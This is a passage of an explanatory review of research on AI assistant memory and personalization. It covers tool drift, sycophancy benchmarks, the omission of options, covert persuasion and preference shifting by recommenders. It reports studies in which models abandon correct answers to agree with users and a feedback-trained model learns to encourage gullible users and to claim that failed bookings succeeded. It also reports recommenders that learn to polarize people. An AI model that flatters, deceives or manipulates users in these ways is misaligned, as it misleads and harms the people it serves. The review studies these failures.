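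The answers were usually too narrow or too cluttered. In the first error, which the researchers call a filter bubble, the assistant offers only suggestions that fit the user's preference, although others would also be welcome. In the second, it offers both personal and general suggestions when the user needs only one kind.

Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, considers how the user would have phrased the request if they had wanted the preference used. It follows a version of Bayes' rule:

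P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) · P(i | m)

Here i is a possible intention, q is the request and m is the stored memory. The first term on the right is the chance that someone with that intention would write this request, and the second is how likely the intention is given the memory. In practice, a language model generates a likely request for each intention and compares it with the real one. Someone who wanted fast music at bedtime would probably have mentioned it, so a plain request for sleep music counts against that intention.

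When a request came with several preferences, the share of cases in which the assistant handled all of them correctly rose from about 1% to 24%. On problem cases from a large commercial assistant, that share rose from 48% to 73%.

### When memory changes what an agent does

Users can see an unwanted personal detail in an answer, but they may never check whether a memory has influenced the settings an agent chose for a tool. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents memories of a user's private life and then a professional task. In one case, an agent that remembers the user skims novels has to check a large product catalogue before merging it. The agent chooses a "quick" check when it should choose a "comprehensive" one.

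The memories in each case reflected one of five tendencies, such as impatience, thrift or comfort with risk. With these memories, eight models changed between 38% and 83% of the critical settings for the worse. With neutral memories, which were just as personal but suggested no such tendency, the models changed only 5% to 12% for the worse. Much of the risk therefore came from the trait the memories implied. Dabas and colleagues had refined their cases to produce as many of these changes as possible, so these rates too describe the worst case.

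Memory software can add to the problem when it shortens an entry. The researchers found that it often dropped the personal context and stored the preference as a general rule. A remark about skimming novels could become "prefers speed", with no mention of novels. Recording what each preference applies to would preserve that information.

In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that memory made agents' choices considerably worse. They ran the same scenarios on OpenClaw and three other memory systems, using six models. On average, agents failed 39% of the time without memory, 61% with OpenClaw's memory, and between 70% and 76% with the other systems. (The paper's introduction gives a failure rate of 5.1% without memory, but no model is below 22.9% in its detailed results.)

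The paper's remedy is MemGate, a small neural network that sits between the memory search and the language model. Ordinary search ranks a memory by how close its embedding v is to the question's embedding q. MemGate changes the score to

score = cos(q, g ⊙ v)

where cos measures closeness, g is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 calculated from both embeddings, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists item by item. The network can thus shrink the parts of a memory's embedding that make it look relevant for the wrong reason. It learned to do this from 1,640 generated examples, each with a question, a suitable memory and an unsuitable one.

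| OpenClaw with GPT-4o-mini | Before | With MemGate |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant use of memory | 27.0% | 3.5% |
| Sycophancy | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| Bad tool settings | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Failed PersistBench control cases | 14.3% | 6.7% |

MemGate nearly eliminated irrelevant use of memories here and also helped the assistant find useful ones. It reduced bad tool settings only slightly with GPT-4o-mini, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it cut the rate from 77–91% to 26–29%, close to the 23% without memory. Sycophancy hardly changed. The researchers attribute the remaining sycophancy partly to the model's tendency to agree, which better search can't remove.

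### Where memory helps

Memory is most clearly useful when it contains a fact that rules out wrong answers. In OpenAI's camera example, ChatGPT names a compatible part and warns the photographer that probably no single trigger will provide automatic exposure for both makes of flash they own. A generic checklist would not include this warning, which could save them from an expensive mistake. Similarly, if a vegetarian asks for a week's meals, a record of their diet saves them from rejecting suggestions that contain meat.

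Location can matter just as much. In another example, someone asks for takeaway food that is still open. ChatGPT suggests restaurants near the user's home in California when its memory is up to date, but when it relies on an outdated memory of a trip, it lists places in Singapore, where it is 5:19 in the morning.

Most of these benefits come from personal facts that people have stated, such as what equipment they own, what they don't eat and where they live. "I live near San Francisco" is a stated fact, although OpenAI classifies it as an implicit preference because the user hasn't asked for local suggestions. The assistant only has to work out how the fact applies to the request. OpenAI's example "don't bring up Stan again" is an explicit setting. Task records help in the same way when work continues over several conversations, and PraxisMemBench has many tasks that an assistant can't complete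 without both a past procedure and a personal fact.

Some useful memories are harder to recognize as relevant. Dabas and colleagues give the example of a user who follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics, which matters for meal planning because it suggests that the user is vegetarian. They tested a relevance filter on 50 such cases, and it kept only 61% of the relevant memories. A strict filter can therefore discard a fact that would have improved the answer, without the user knowing.

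None of these studies compares the five kinds of entry directly, so they can't show how much an inferred preference adds once the assistant has the stated facts. They do suggest how much each should influence an answer. Renata's need to live within an hour of her mother should dominate a search for flats, because a flat three hours away is useless to her. "Prefers job security to higher pay" should at most add a question about the notice period to an answer about job offers, without removing the higher-paid job from the list.

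## How remembered beliefs make an assistant agree too readily

Suppose Renata tells the assistant that employers withdraw job offers from people who ask for more money. The assistant replies that this rarely happens if the request is polite, but she isn't convinced. The extraction step then saves "Believes that negotiating salary puts an offer at risk." The entry accurately records her view but leaves out the assistant's reply. A month later, she asks in a new chat whether people usually negotiate a first offer. She doesn't mention her view, but the saved entry is in the prompt, and the assistant may adjust its answer to agree with her.

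*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this process called MIST. It starts from 398 science and medicine questions and 200 short moral dilemmas on which most people agree. For each one, a language model invented a user with a plausible mistaken belief that leads to a wrong answer. Two models then acted out a conversation in which the user defended the belief and the assistant kindly corrected it. Finally, the researchers asked a model the original question with no context, with the full conversation, and with the entries a memory system had extracted from the conversation.

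Their measure of sycophancy counts only questions that the model first got right:

S = P(y = b | y₀ = a)

Here y₀ is the model's answer without any context, a is the correct answer, b is the wrong answer that the user's belief points to, and y is the answer in the condition being tested. S is therefore the share of initially correct answers that switch to the user's error. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

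| What the model received | Moral dilemmas | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| The full conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Entries from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Entries from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Entries from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The first row isn't zero, presumably because the model's answers vary slightly from run to run. GPT-5.2 answered about 190 of the 200 moral dilemmas correctly without context. With Mem0, it switched to the user's error on nearly 80 of those, and its accuracy fell to 55.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The other four models also did worse with Mem0 than with the full conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of switching to the user's error on moral dilemmas rose from 1.6% to 40.2%.

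An assistant in everyday use would switch answers much less often than in this test, because the simulated user had already discussed the same situation that the question described. Mem0 also supplied almost nothing else, only one or two entries totalling about 47 tokens. The gap between the two columns may reflect how strongly the model favors its own answer. A chemistry question has one right answer whatever the user thinks, but a model may treat the user's values as relevant to a moral question.

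### What extraction leaves out

One dilemma concerns Mauricio, who has a cold and an important work seminar to attend. In the simulated conversation, the user argued that turning up ill shows dedication, and the assistant warned about spreading the illness and burning out. Mem0 stored only the user's argument, and the model switched to the wrong answer. When the researchers replaced the entry with a summary of both sides, the model kept the right answer.

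They also varied the conversation. In one version the assistant agreed with the mistake, in another it firmly corrected the mistake, and in a third the user eventually accepted the correction. The table gives GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate on the moral dilemmas.

| Memory | Assistant agrees | Assistant corrects | User accepts the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 15.5% | 5.3% | 0.9% |
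| Zep | 24.8% | 15.7% | 6.3% |
| MemOS | 43.7% | 31.0% | 5.8% |
| Mem0 | 43.7% | 42.1% | 6.9% |

The assistant's correction made almost no difference with Mem0, which works mainly from what the user says. It helped more with Zep, which also keeps some of the assistant's statements. A retraction by the user helped with every system because the user's words then contained the right answer. In ordinary use, though, a user who accepts a correction may stop replying, and then Mem0 has no retraction to extract.

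Correct beliefs also influenced the model. When the user was right and the model had at first been wrong, Mem0's entries led it to the correct answer in 87% of moral dilemmas and 38% of science questions. The 87% figure is based on only about ten dilemmas per run, because GPT-5.2 got so few wrong. Still, the model seems to give remembered views extra weight whether or not they are true.

To find the cause, Bensal and colleagues changed the prompt's contents and its wording separately. With a minimal prompt, the sycophancy rate on moral dilemmas was 12.6% for the original conversation and 27.7% for the extracted entries. Changing only the wording, by presenting the original conversation in the prompt normally used for memories, raised the rate from 12.6% to 21.4%.

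Extraction also shortens the text, which could itself do harm. To test this, the researchers replaced the extracted entries with summaries of many lengths. The rate at which the assistant agreed too readily showed no steady trend with length, and at every length it was lower than with extracted entries. On average, it was 57% of the rate for extracted entries on moral dilemmas and 45% on science questions. So a short memory can work well if it keeps the correction.

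### Three repairs

The researchers then tried three changes to Mem0. They used a separate set of 1,986 questions about long conversations to check whether each change made the system worse at recalling facts.

| Change | Sycophancy on moral dilemmas | Correct answers on the recall test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that memories may be opinions or mistakes | 26.5% | 72.6% |
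| Include the assistant's messages in extraction | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Replace the entries with a summary of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summary worked best, though its rate was still about twice that of the full conversation. It can't reconcile new information with old summaries, so it would probably get worse as conversations accumulate. Including the assistant's messages caused a stranger problem, because the researchers relabelled them as the user's to make Mem0 read them. In one dilemma, about a man named John who wants to leave his girlfriend, the resulting entry attributed to the user both the belief that John should break up by text and the assistant's opposite view that breakups should happen in person.

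A better entry would record each speaker's view separately: "Renata thinks negotiating could cost her an offer. The assistant disagreed, and she wasn't persuaded." Bensal and colleagues recommend this approach but didn't test it.

Better extraction can't solve the whole problem, because even the full conversation can mislead the model. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems on factual questions where something in the user's history pointed to a wrong answer. In one example, the user remembers learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% correctly without memory, 62% with the full conversation, and between 56% and 63% with the memory systems. This fits the first column of the MIST results, where the full conversation also did more harm when the assistant had agreed with the mistake, leaving no correction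 in the transcript.

In three of the systems that Xiang and colleagues examined, just over 60% of errors occurred because the model misused a relevant memory that the system had found. Telling the model to use memory only when appropriate raised accuracy when the user's memory conflicted with evidence, by 32 percentage points when the model had the full conversation, but lowered it by 13 to 21 points on questions that called for a personalized answer. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points, so a user who suspects a mistake and asks the assistant to check may get a worse answer.

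### What happened with real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI put more of the blame on the ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because OpenAI's launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy at the time.

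Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, looked for such an effect in real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI, making 90 requests each on average. A model then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile.

The researchers took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from posters the community had judged to be in the wrong. They rewrote the stories so that any student could plausibly have asked, "Was I wrong?" They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges in 81.5% of a sample of 300.

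| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For the first three models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. As in MIST, condensing the history may have removed something that restrained the model. But the profile also came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information. Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated, machine-written conversations also raised agreement, by 5 points in GPT 4.1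 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

A second experiment measured political mirroring, in which a model frames an issue from the user's point of view without openly agreeing with them. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained one policy the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to the student's conversations. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation reflected their politics.

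The conversations made no significant difference overall. The explanations moved toward a student's politics only when the model could work them out. To check whether it could, the researchers had students rate the model's description of their views. When students rated it "very accurate", the explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher than when the model had made no guess.

The study is limited because all the participants were students and the researchers couldn't test the memory features of commercial assistants, which may build profiles more carefully.

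### Later models

The closest replication is *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026). They wrote 3,298 messages for particular simulated users to send, each designed to draw agreement from the assistant. They labelled the claim in each message in advance so that they could count only inappropriate agreement, since agreeing with a true statement isn't sycophantic.

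Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect, which suggests that models respond to the fit between the profile and the message. The effect weakened when 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the profile from the message. Unlike in Jain's study, long conversations with no personal content slightly reduced agreement.

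Memory profiles still increase sycophancy in newer models, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller average effect, and the best model barely changed. GPT 5.1's result in the earlier study now looks less like an exception. Apparently, some models don't become much more sycophantic when given a description of the user.

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models randomly chosen user profiles that covered age, education, personality and similar traits. The profiles had a benefit when users asked for personal advice, because models were warmer but also challenged the user's view of the problem more often. When models judged the Reddit stories, the profile didn't change how much responsibility they assigned to the user. But in debates it made models more open to the user's position,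 and in longer exchanges with one model, rebuttals full of personal experience made it abandon its position significantly more often.

The Reddit result conflicts with what Jain and colleagues found on similar stories. One possible reason is that Kelley and Riedl gave the models no instructions for using the profile. If that is the reason, a company could reduce the problem by rewriting a few lines of its prompt.

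### A ban on inferences wouldn't be enough

The harmful entries in MIST are personal facts that users stated, not guesses about their character, and Mem0 usually recorded them faithfully. Many of the entries behind the sycophancy that Pulipaka and colleagues found are also stated personal facts. A company that banned inferred preferences and dispositions would still store such facts, and a provenance label would correctly show that they came from the user's own words.

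A task memory can also make an assistant agree too readily, because the reason recorded with a decision may be false. For example, the task record "Accept without negotiating, because asking could lose the offer" contains Renata's mistake.

Checking that entries are true and relevant doesn't remove the risk. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) selected test questions whose stored memories were both true and relevant, and adding those memories still lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the questions came from benchmarks designed to expose such failures and the percentages would fit a sample as small as 75. Bensal and colleagues trained a small model to predict from the text which memories would mislead GPT-5.2, with little success. A filter that reads entries one at a time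 may lack the information it needs, because "Renata is an analyst" is harmless in most conversations and misleading only when it leads the assistant to trust her arithmetic.

A designer could leave users' beliefs about how the world works out of memory and store only what users want, own or have to do. That would remove most of the entries that do harm in MIST. But it would also make the assistant a worse tutor, because a tutor needs to remember that a student thinks heavy objects fall faster in order to come back to it. For such uses, the belief has to stay in memory along with the correction.

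A ban on inferences would help more with political mirroring, because the students' conversations often contained only indirect evidence of their politics. But the ban wouldn't help if the assistant searched the old chats directly.

### Tailoring and withholding

People want an assistant to adapt to them, so it shouldn't aim to give everyone the same answer. Kelley and Riedl argue that personalization should ideally affect how a model communicates, such as its tone and warmth, but not what it claims is true. Ning and colleagues give the example of a user who is a cardiologist. An assistant can use that fact to explain a new guideline in technical language. But if the cardiologist prefers treatment A and the patient's results favour treatment B, the user's profession is no reason to recommend A.

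That distinction is a good start, but it is too strict about some recommendations. Renata's wishes and circumstances, such as needing to live near her mother, can properly change what an assistant suggests, not just how it describes the options. Her beliefs about salary negotiations shouldn't change its advice about them, because those beliefs can't affect what employers do.

The Mauricio dilemma is harder because it involves values. Someone who prizes dedication might reasonably want advice that reflects that, and an assistant could say, "If showing commitment matters most to you, here is the case for going." But going also harms the colleagues who catch the cold, and they haven't agreed to live by the user's values. A multiple-choice test also doesn't let the model explain whose values its answer rests on, so MIST can't distinguish a model that openly tailors its advice to the user's values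 from one that silently agrees with the user.

An assistant can also mislead by leaving things out. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for open-ended advice and measured what share of the options useful to a particular user appeared in the answer. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 87% without personal information to 34% with a profile. The omitted options varied with the user's gender, age and physical health. The figures are rough because a language model drew up the lists of useful options, and human reviewers agreed with it about 84% of the time.

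Asking models to first consider whether the personal information was necessary restored few of the missing useful options. When GPT-5.4-mini had both a profile and retrieved memories, this step raised its share of the useful options from 39% to 45%, compared with 87% when it had no personal information. But the same step nearly eliminated irrelevant personal remarks in several models. Wang and colleagues conclude that stopping a model from mentioning the user is easier than stopping the profile from shaping its choices.

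The political explanations raise the same issue. An assistant asked for one immigration policy has to choose, and a policy that suits the reader may be a good example. But a reader who assumes the choice is neutral could overestimate how many people share their view, even if nobody intended to persuade them. The assistant could avoid this by saying that it picked a policy close to the reader's views and naming one that opponents favour.

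One way to check for withholding is to generate the answer with and without memory and compare the two. Jain and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for detecting sycophancy. If only the vocabulary, examples or order differ, the assistant has tailored its explanation. If the answer with memory leaves out a fact, a risk or a serious option, the user's wants or needs should explain why, as when a diet rules out a recipe. The user's disagreement doesn't justify the omission, because people who are wrong about something have the most to gain from being told.

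When Renata asks for help replying to her job offer, the assistant can therefore write the short, warm acceptance she wants to send. It should also tell her that she could still ask for more money, and that the employer is unlikely to withdraw the offer over a polite request.

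## Whether a model of the person makes manipulation easier

An assistant that agrees with Renata too readily does so by accident, but someone could also use its memory deliberately to push her toward a choice that suits them. Suppose a recruitment firm pays the assistant's maker a fee for every job offer a user accepts. If the assistant uses local salary figures to argue that Renata's offer is fair, it is trying to persuade her with evidence she can check. If its memory contains "avoids conflict" and it therefore warns her that asking for more might annoy her new manager, it is manipulating her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation along these lines, as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making.

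A model of the person could make manipulation easier in three ways. In targeted persuasion, someone uses the model to choose the message most likely to persuade that person. In approval training, a company trains its system to earn good ratings or longer visits, and the system learns which users reward bad answers, even though nobody set out to manipulate them. In preference shifting, the system changes what people want so that they become easier to satisfy.

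### Targeted persuasion

The best-known evidence for targeted persuasion comes from three Facebook advertising campaigns that Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) ran, which reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers had no personality scores for these people, so they targeted users who had liked pages popular with, for example, extraverts or introverts. Adverts written to match the trait got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones.

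Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook's software shows each advert to people who are likely to respond. The people who saw a matching advert may therefore have differed from the others in more than personality. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. Purchases were also rare. One campaign, for a beauty retailer, reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 sales.

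Later experiments with language models randomly assigned people to conditions. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write single political messages for more than 8,000 people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 adults in the UK.

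| Experiment | Information used for tailoring | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debates, 2025 | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics | With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing agreement; without it, GPT-4 had no significant advantage |
| Single messages, 2024 | Demographic and political details | No significant difference: opinions moved 4.8 points with tailoring and 6.2 without |
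| Conversations, 2025 | Initial opinion, the reasons for it, and up to nine demographic and political details | Tailoring added 0.43 points |

The debates are the outlier, and their result is weaker evidence for tailoring than it looks. The main comparison was between AI and human opponents. The AI had a significant advantage when it had personal data and an insignificant one when it didn't, but that doesn't prove that the data made the difference. The 0.43-point gain in the largest experiment is an average over three ways of using personal data, none of which ever added more than a point. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive.

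AI can also be very persuasive without knowing much about its audience. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did by supplying information, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

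A richer model of the person might still have a larger effect. The experiments tailored messages using about as many facts as a questionnaire collects, whereas an assistant may have months of conversations to draw on. The debaters and models were also talking to strangers, and people may listen differently to an assistant they have used every day for a year.

An assistant's guesses about personality are often wrong, which removes much of any benefit from matching a message to a trait. Suppose its ratings put 59% of people on the correct side of the median for a trait. Then 59% get the message that suits them and 41% get the one that doesn't, so a company using these ratings gains only 18% (59 minus 41) of what it would gain from knowing which side everyone was on.

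Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied personalization with a chatbot that wasn't trying to persuade anyone. For five days, 992 people talked to it about their relationships. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

Neither kind of personalization made people feel closer to the chatbot. In a final task, participants had to think of new uses for a household object, and neither kind made them accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions. People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but this was an exploratory result among many comparisons and could be due to chance. The researchers also told the chatbot not to speculate beyond what people had stated, so the trial can't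 show what inferred dispositions would add.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

An everyday assistant could argue a little at a time instead of all at once. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they gave some participants' chatbots a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone). These chatbots were told to argue briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally.

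Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in a yes-or-no vote. One openly persuasive conversation, which another group had at the end, moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers tailored only which side the chatbot argued. Participants in every group could upload a document describing their preferences from an assistant they already used, but the researchers didn't test its effect.

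The chatbot covertly mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. A model of the person might help a chatbot find more openings, but participants whose earlier chats suggested the most openings were no more persuaded than those with the fewest, even though they went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations. A typical covert mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open conversation.

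Participants also rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company would lose customers. A determined company could probably persuade people more effectively than this deliberately restrained instruction did, for instance by training a model to persuade. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on issues where people's views are more settled.

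### Approval training

Companies can collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free, and training a model on them should make its answers more satisfying. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) investigates what else a model might learn from these ratings. The researchers had simulated users rate answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, trained it toward the answers those users liked, and repeated the process.

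In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them and kept giving everyone else sensible advice. It recognized them from background information implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and other cues also worked.

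A model can raise its ratings by encouraging some users only if it can tell which users like encouragement. As a rough illustration, suppose users give 1 point to an answer they like and 0 to one they don't, and that 98% like sensible advice while the other 2% like encouragement. Giving everyone sensible advice scores 0.98 on average, and giving everyone encouragement scores 0.02. A model that recognizes the 2% can encourage only them, give everyone else sensible advice, and score 1.

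Companies also train models on ratings from paid annotators. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about these people, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most of them share. When users give the ratings, memory can put a description of the user in the prompt.

This kind of targeting is hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the model that targeted the 2% scored about the same as the original. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could catch covert persuasion by sending a chatbot the same prompts over time and looking for changes. But if the manipulation depends on what the assistant remembers, an auditor with an empty account won't see it, so auditors would need test accounts with realistic histories, including those of vulnerable people.

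The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. In another setting, the model had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When a second model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lies stopped, but the first model began talking users out of booking.

These results came from a simulation with a small model from 2024 and users whom the researchers had designed to reward bad answers. Real people also reward some bad answers. In experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026), participants preferred flattering answers about their personal conflicts and trusted the flattering model more, although its answers left them less willing to make peace. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update showed that the problem can reach a released product, but the update made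 ChatGPT more agreeable in general, so it isn't evidence that a deployed assistant has learned to pick out a susceptible minority.

### Preference shifting

Research on preference shifting comes mostly from recommender systems. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers u, and the item the user picks as another list x. The system's reward is the user's engagement with that item:

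rₜ = uₜ · xₜ

What the system shows also affects what the user wants next. In simplified form, if s is the selection on the screen,

uₜ₊₁ = f(uₜ, sₜ)

where f stands for whatever process changes people's tastes. A system that maximizes only today's reward takes u as given. One that maximizes the total over many days can earn more by changing u, even if that costs it some engagement today.

Suppose a news feed can show Renata either career advice or alarming stories about layoffs. She has a 50% chance of clicking on career advice and a 30% chance of clicking on a layoff story. A week of career advice doesn't change her interests. A week of layoff stories makes her anxious and raises her chance of clicking on another one to 90%.

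| | Career advice in both weeks | Layoff stories in both weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Week 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total reward | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| The same items, valued by her original interests | 1.0 | 0.6 |

If a feed is chosen to maximize Renata's clicks over one week, it shows her career advice. Over two weeks, it shows her layoff stories, even if nobody tells the system to frighten her, because she clicks more when she is anxious.

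Carroll and colleagues propose to penalize such shifts by also valuing each item according to preferences the system didn't create. The system then maximizes

Σ (uₜ·xₜ + ν₁u₀·xₜ + ν₂nₜ·xₜ)

where u₀ is what the user wanted at the start, n is what the user would have come to want without the system's influence, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of each. The n term matters because people change for their own reasons. If Renata's hospital announced job cuts, she would start reading about layoffs anyway, and a system tied to her original interests would go on offering her career advice. The researchers estimate n by simulating a recommender that picks items at random.

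If Renata's interests wouldn't have changed by themselves, n equals u₀. With both weights set to 1, career advice scores 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 and layoff stories score 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.4, so the feed shows career advice.

The researchers tried this on simulated users. Each column below values the chosen items by a different set of preferences.

| System | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences without its influence |
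|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term system got the most engagement by changing people so much that their original selves would have given its choices a negative value. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree. The penalty also requires an estimate of what each user wants and would have wanted, so a model of the person is part of the safeguard.

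In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates people's opinions to increase long-term engagement. They call tampering learnable if the system can raise its reward by changing what users want. They say a system exploits it if the system has learned to make different recommendations than it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't change anyone's preferences.

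In one simulation, a recommender showed users 30 political articles one at a time. It learned to use roughly the first quarter to identify which side a user was on. Next it showed mostly articles from the opposing side, which users rarely clicked on but which hardened their views. In the second half, it showed articles from their own side, which they now clicked on more often. For centrists, whom this strategy didn't affect, it kept to what they already liked.

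A crude alternative that tried sources at random and then kept to the most successful one earned similar rewards, so the system had learned to polarize people for very little gain. It had no written description of any user, only six numbers that counted how many articles from each side it had shown them and how many they had clicked on. A company could therefore ban entries such as "avoids conflict" and still end up with a system that profiles and polarizes its users.

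Both simulations had the effect built in. Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed simulated users to become more polarized when shown opposing articles, based loosely on studies of social media. Carroll and colleagues made simulated people with certain preferences more predictable, and so easier to engage. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative preference shifts in practice "has yet to be measured".

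Experiments on real platforms have since tested whether feeds change people's opinions, with mixed results. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. People spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarization didn't measurably change. On X, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that switching people from a chronological to a ranked feed moved some of their political opinions in a conservative direction. Neither experiment shows that a system learned to change opinions because doing so raised engagement, which is what the simulations are about.

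An assistant that remembers inferred preferences could shift them without any long-term planning. Suppose it stores "prefers job security to higher pay" and then shows Renata mostly public-sector jobs. She picks the best of them, and the assistant counts her choice as more evidence that she wants security. After a year of reading mostly about secure jobs, she may well come to prefer security, partly because the assistant stored that she did.

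### Advertising

Advertisers have a reason to pay for targeted persuasion, and some companies already use people's conversations with an assistant to choose adverts. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start doing this in most regions that December. In its example, someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking might later see adverts for hiking boots. Meta said it wouldn't choose adverts using conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation.

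OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It said it would match adverts to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier reactions to adverts. It also said that adverts wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers wouldn't see users' chats or memories, and that users could turn personalization off. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would remain advert-free.

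These announcements describe matching adverts by topic and past activity, not by personality. Showing an advert for a CV service beside a question about CVs requires no model of the person. But ChatGPT's memory also draws on past chats, so the evidence that could support a sentence like "avoids conflict" is already available for choosing adverts. The promise to keep adverts separate from answers is more important, because Renata can recognize an advert and discount it, but she can't do that with advice influenced by advertising.

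### What plans and deadlines reveal

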